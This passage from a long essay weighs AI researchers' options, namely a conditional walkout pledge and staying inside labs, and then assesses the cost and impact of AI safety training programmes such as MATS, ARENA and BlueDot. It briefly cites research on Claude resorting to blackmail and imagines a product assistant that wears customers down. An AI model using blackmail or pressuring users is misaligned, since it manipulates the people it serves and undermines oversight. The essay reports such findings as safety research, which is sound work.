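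These protections help most with retaliation, but some of the other losses remain. An engineer who wins a case against her employer may recover her job and back pay, but the case can easily last longer than the 60 days her visa allows. No whistleblower law compensates her for shares she gives up by resigning voluntarily.

### A pledge that depends on other people

A proposal from May 2026 is meant to solve the problem of the 200 researchers. Each person would promise to stop working to make AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues across the frontier labs promised the same. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would first survey researchers about what terms they would accept. A website would then show the number of pledges at each company, with the company names hidden, so everyone could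 see how close the total was to the number needed.

The condition removes the worst outcome for the engineer. If too few people sign, she keeps her job and loses almost nothing. If enough sign, she loses her 5 points but gets the 10-point change. The idea comes partly from biology, where researchers agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. But far fewer people worked on mirror life, and it had no customers or trillion-dollar companies behind it.

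Secrecy is hard to maintain in practice because the organisers must check that each person really works at a lab. Otherwise, pranksters and campaigners could fill the list. The obvious way to check is to send a message to the person's work email address, but the employer may be able to read it. The proposal offers no method that avoids this risk.

Enforcing a pledge to stop work is even harder. Once 200 people have stopped, any one of them can gain by quietly going back, and nobody can hold an anonymous signatory to the pledge. The people most at risk of dismissal or deportation would have the strongest reason to break it. Researchers in China might face scrutiny from their government as well as their employer.

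A critic of the plan also questioned how much time a walkout would gain. The critic estimated in the spring that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would fail unless staff at companies such as xAI joined it. Progress may also depend more on computing power and data than on individual researchers. The proposal's author accepted that the less trustworthy labs were close behind, and that researchers' influence might be shrinking as AI takes over their work.

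The author argues that even an unused pledge would be useful. A large total would show governments that researchers are willing to make sacrifices, which signing the July statement did not require. A small total would supposedly help too, by showing that the industry won't restrain itself. The second argument is weak because a small total could also mean that researchers distrusted the website, feared losing their visas or weren't worried.

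### Staying to do more good

Most people who agreed with Coxon stayed in their jobs, and some have a serious case for doing so. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". The company argues, as The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* describes it, that meaningful safety research needs access to the most advanced models. Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude's blackmail, for example, depended on access to Anthropic's models and training.

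If the most worried tenth of a company's staff resigned, the rest would make the next release decision without them. By contrast, OpenAI announced the day after Coxon resigned that Christiano was joining its board and safety committee, where he will have more influence over the company than an employee who objects usually has.

The case for staying is weaker for someone who makes models more capable. She may say that leaving would achieve nothing because the company would replace her within months. But if the replacement would do the same work, all she gains by staying is her salary and whatever influence she has on colleagues. A safety researcher with rare skills has a better argument for staying, if her managers use her findings.

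Anyone in this position will have a hard time judging her own reasons, because the choice she believes is best for the world is also the one that pays her. She could write down in advance what would make her leave, such as an executive overruling a failed safety test, and give a copy to a friend outside the company.

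## Courses, fellowships and workshops for AI professionals

Few courses are designed for people who share alignment researchers' worries but want to stay in ordinary engineering jobs. ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, picks participants partly for "their likelihood to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development". An engineer who builds an insurer's claims assistant and only wants to test it better would be a weak candidate.

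Most training in the field aims to move people into safety research or policy, which organisers call field-building. Organisers have launched more than 20 research fellowships over the past few years, according to Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, estimates in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that at least $70 million has gone into this kind of training.

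### Calls and part-time courses

Vael Gates, who interviewed the 97 researchers in 2022, later founded Arkose, a non-profit that tried to interest mid-career machine-learning professionals in safety research. Its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. They found 179 of the 311 by emailing people who had published papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

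Arkose reported that 78% of these professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, so the 78% is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered right after the call, so they could only have been predicting what they would do. Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise money, and funders gave it little or no explanation. Its staff guessed that funders might have feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

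BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale. It started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which students take in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most begin with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialise, for example in technical AI safety. BlueDot Impact has trained over 10,000 people, a total that includes courses on other subjects such as biosecurity. It has raised $71 million, or about $7,100 per person trained, but the courses have probably cost much less because BlueDot also gives grants and is still expanding.

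BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot writes on the same website that only a few thousand people in total are "working to make AI go well". Unless BlueDot's graduates make up most of that field, either many of their roles are outside it or the 25% applies to only some of the graduates.

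### Bootcamps and mentored research

ARENA teaches people who can already program. They work in pairs through an optional week on neural networks, then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and testing language models, and finish with a project. For the course in May and June 2026, 571 people applied and 26 finished. Their average rating of their own ability to test language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and they estimated that learning all the material by themselves would have taken nearly ten weeks.

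Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA for 2025. ARENA reports that its autumn 2025 course had 27 participants and its January 2026 course had 29. If the grant paid for three courses of about that size, each place cost roughly £10,000. If it paid for two, each cost nearly £15,000. ML4Good's bootcamps cost less, at about €30,000 for some 20 people, or €1,500 per person, according to an automatic summary by the EA Forum Team.

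When ARENA's summer course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but ARENA states that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were going through hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants had spent those weeks in ARENA's shared office.

MATS pays fellows to spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor, who might work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, an independent institute or the UK's AI Security Institute. In summer 2026 each fellow received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals, according to MATS. Ryan Kidd of MATS puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS says its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

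### Workshops for researchers

The research non-profit FAR.AI holds invitation-only alignment workshops. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, which took place just before NeurIPS so that people could travel to both. More than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, and more than 150 attended the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*.

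Participants listen to talks and arrange private meetings through an app. *My First AI Safety Workshop* describes scheduling three or four meetings a day at a workshop in London. Its writer was a fellow of ERA, the Cambridge programme that supported Field's survey. ERA accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop were invited. These events therefore help people who already know the subject meet one another, but do little for someone who has never heard of scalable oversight.

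The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* was off the record by default. That may help lab employees speak frankly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether attendees did anything differently afterwards. FAR.AI publishes attendance figures and recordings, but nobody appears to have followed up with the attendees.

Workshops at the big machine-learning conferences are more open, because anyone with a conference ticket can walk in. Researchers submit short papers and present posters. The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered prizes for papers that included an analysis of their relevance to existential risk. A researcher at NeurIPS to present work on image recognition might look in between sessions, so these workshops are one of the few kinds of outreach that sceptics encounter without applying for anything. But engineers whose employers don't send them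 to research conferences won't encounter them.

### From 2,203 applicants to 96 people

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives unusually full figures for the summer 2026 fellowship, though the last two rows of the table are estimates.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
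| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |
| Took part (estimate) | 120 | 5% |
| Later work on AI safety (estimate) | 96 | 4% |

Language models scored applications in the early stages, and 1,399 people, nearly two-thirds of applicants, dropped out before any mentor reviewed them. MATS takes about 120 fellows in each round. Kidd reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. At that rate, 96 of 120 fellows would go on to work in the field, or one for every 23 applicants. This year's fellows may do worse, because they will compete for jobs with graduates of many newer programmes.

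At $40,800 each, 120 MATS fellows cost about $4.9 million. If none of the 96 who entered the field would have done so without MATS, that is $51,000 for each person added. But people who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, and some would have entered the field anyway.

| Share of the 96 who would have entered anyway | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | $51,000 |
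| 50% | 48 | $102,000 |
| 75% | 24 | $204,000 |
| 90% | about 10 | $510,000 |

Thomas-Walters also points out that even a fellow who needed MATS to get a job adds nobody to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that were true of half the 48 people in the second row, the fellowship would have added 24 people at a cost of $204,000 each.

Kidd replies that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers quickly, whether or not they would have entered eventually. The table omits the benefit of speed. If 48 of the 96 would have entered anyway, but six months later, MATS also gained the field 24 years of work. That matters a good deal to someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

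### How many would have entered anyway?

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suspects it did so because it had trouble raising money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

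In a survey of MATS alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

In a later survey, 123 alumni described how MATS had helped them. MATS reports that the most common answer, given by 32 people, was better research or technical skills. Another 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to what the field produces, while a stronger CV or a good reference may mostly change which applicant gets a job, although it also saves the employer some work in choosing. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

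Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on a waiting list, and many were probably nearly as good as those who got in. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. If 80% of the 126 people with offers were working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of the waiting list, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and could find most people's jobs on LinkedIn.

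Comparing MATS participants with people on the waiting list would partly measure MATS against its competitors, because some of those on the list will join another fellowship. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good also objected that a study of borderline applicants would leave out a bootcamp's three best participants, who are the main reason to run it and may achieve more than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the course.

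Other commenters suggested choosing among good applicants by lottery, which would give clearer results. Kidd resisted this because mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and because waiting 6 to 18 months for results seems too long to people who expect transformative AI soon. Neither objection rules out checking what applicants who were narrowly rejected last year are doing now. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next intake.

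### Criticisms of field-building

Some critics fear that the graduates will intensify the race between AI labs. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches are just as useful for general AI development. In a 2024 MATS survey, three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic, as Jacob Coxon later did. By a rough count, around 30 of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships were at frontier labs but outside the safety teams.

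Thirty people can't do much to speed up companies that employ roughly 14,000. The criticism is harder to answer for people who join the safety teams, because safety work such as training on human feedback can make a model easier to sell. Their defenders reply that without them the labs would check the same models less carefully. This reply is most convincing where safety staff can delay a release.

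The programmes also recruit from a narrow social circle, as their own documents show. ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, because it wants people who already know something about the subject. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the programme scores applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matches a reference ordering. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicts selection better than any other kind of reference.

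A bootcamp with 26 places has a sensible reason to select this way, because it doesn't want to give one to somebody who will use the training to build a better advertising system. But a machine-learning professor who doubts that instrumental convergence applies to language models might lose marks for ranking the risks in the wrong order, even though his objections could help a field full of people who share the same worries. Arkose did write to people outside that group, but it ran out of money.

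Training places may also outnumber jobs. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to finish in 2026 are about twice the number of full-time safety staff counted in September 2025. Even if the field doubled in a year, it would create only about 1,100 jobs. More than a fifth of the alumni in the count of nine fellowships had attended at least one other, so there are fewer people looking for work than there are places, but many will still be disappointed.

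Hiring depends on supervision as well as money. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. They therefore hire people who need little supervision, preferably those a trusted colleague has worked with. They also expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Kairos and Constellation see a greater shortage of generalists, who run programmes and organisations, than of new researchers.

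Field-builders can partly answer the objection that graduates take jobs equally good candidates would have filled, because some graduates create jobs. Kidd says that about 10% of MATS's earlier alumni founded safety organisations or teams. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, now runs Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". One organisation that employs dozens of people could have more impact than many graduates who took such jobs, but programmes can't count on finding a founder like this in every intake.

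Another criticism is that the word "safety" can improve a company's image without changing its products. A lab can mentor fellows, put its name on their papers and send speakers to alignment workshops while its release process stays the same. This can happen without bad faith. The people MATS interviewed described safety research and production as separate jobs at frontier labs, so someone still has to persuade the production engineers to use a fellow's method.

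Some safety research changes products, as Anthropic's work on Claude's blackmail did. To show that fellows' research does too, a lab would have to name a training method it adopted or a release it delayed because of a fellow's work. MATS reports more than 150 papers by its fellows and over 7,400 citations, which show that other researchers read the work but not that any product team used it.

### Engineers who stay in product work

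Much less training exists for people who want to do their present jobs more safely. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) comes fairly close to offering it. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for professionals and students who can't leave their work, studies or families for months. The programme removes the biggest practical obstacle, but as the paper's title suggests, it is still meant to supply the safety field with engineers and researchers. BlueDot's courses also fit around a job, but its website promises to get students into AI safety careers "fast".

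Even the career programmes have been reaching fewer engineers. Seven of the 29 participants in the January 2026 ARENA course were software engineers. In the summer course, one of the 26 participants was a software engineer, eight were doctoral students, and eight were already in safety jobs or fellowships.

Universities can reach engineers before they choose an employer. Stanford has offered an introductory course on AI safety, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught one at Harvard in autumn 2025. Nobody seems to have counted how many universities offer such courses or how many students enrol. These courses also don't reach people who graduated ten years ago, including many of the engineers now building on AI models.

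Training inside companies is even harder to observe. The MATS interviews suggest that frontier labs mostly assign existing engineers to put safety methods into products, because those engineers know the company's systems. They presumably learn the safety methods from colleagues, but an engineer at an insurance company is unlikely to have colleagues who know them.

These programmes can train only a small share of the workforce. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, which would provide about 360 places. ML4Good has room for about 240 people a year and ARENA for perhaps 80. If a quarter of Codex's weekly users in February were building AI products, that would be 400,000 engineers, and these three programmes together could train fewer than one in 500 of them a year. BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would make up only 2.5% of that group, even if all of them were product engineers.

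Some of the teaching material would suit product engineers with little change. In ARENA's week on testing language models, participants list ways a model could cause harm, write tests for them and run the tests on working agents. The insurance engineer could do all of this with her claims assistant. She could skip the week on interpretability, because she rents her model and can't look inside it. ARENA puts its material online, and other organisers already reuse it. CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York listed by the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, builds on ARENA's curriculum, though it too prepares people for safety work.

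The way organisers measure success may help explain why nobody has built more for engineers like her. If she took a week's course, discovered that her assistant was wearing customers down, fixed it and stayed in insurance, organisers who judge a course by its placement rate would count her as a failure. To see what she had gained, they would have to ask her employer six months later which tests her team runs before a release.
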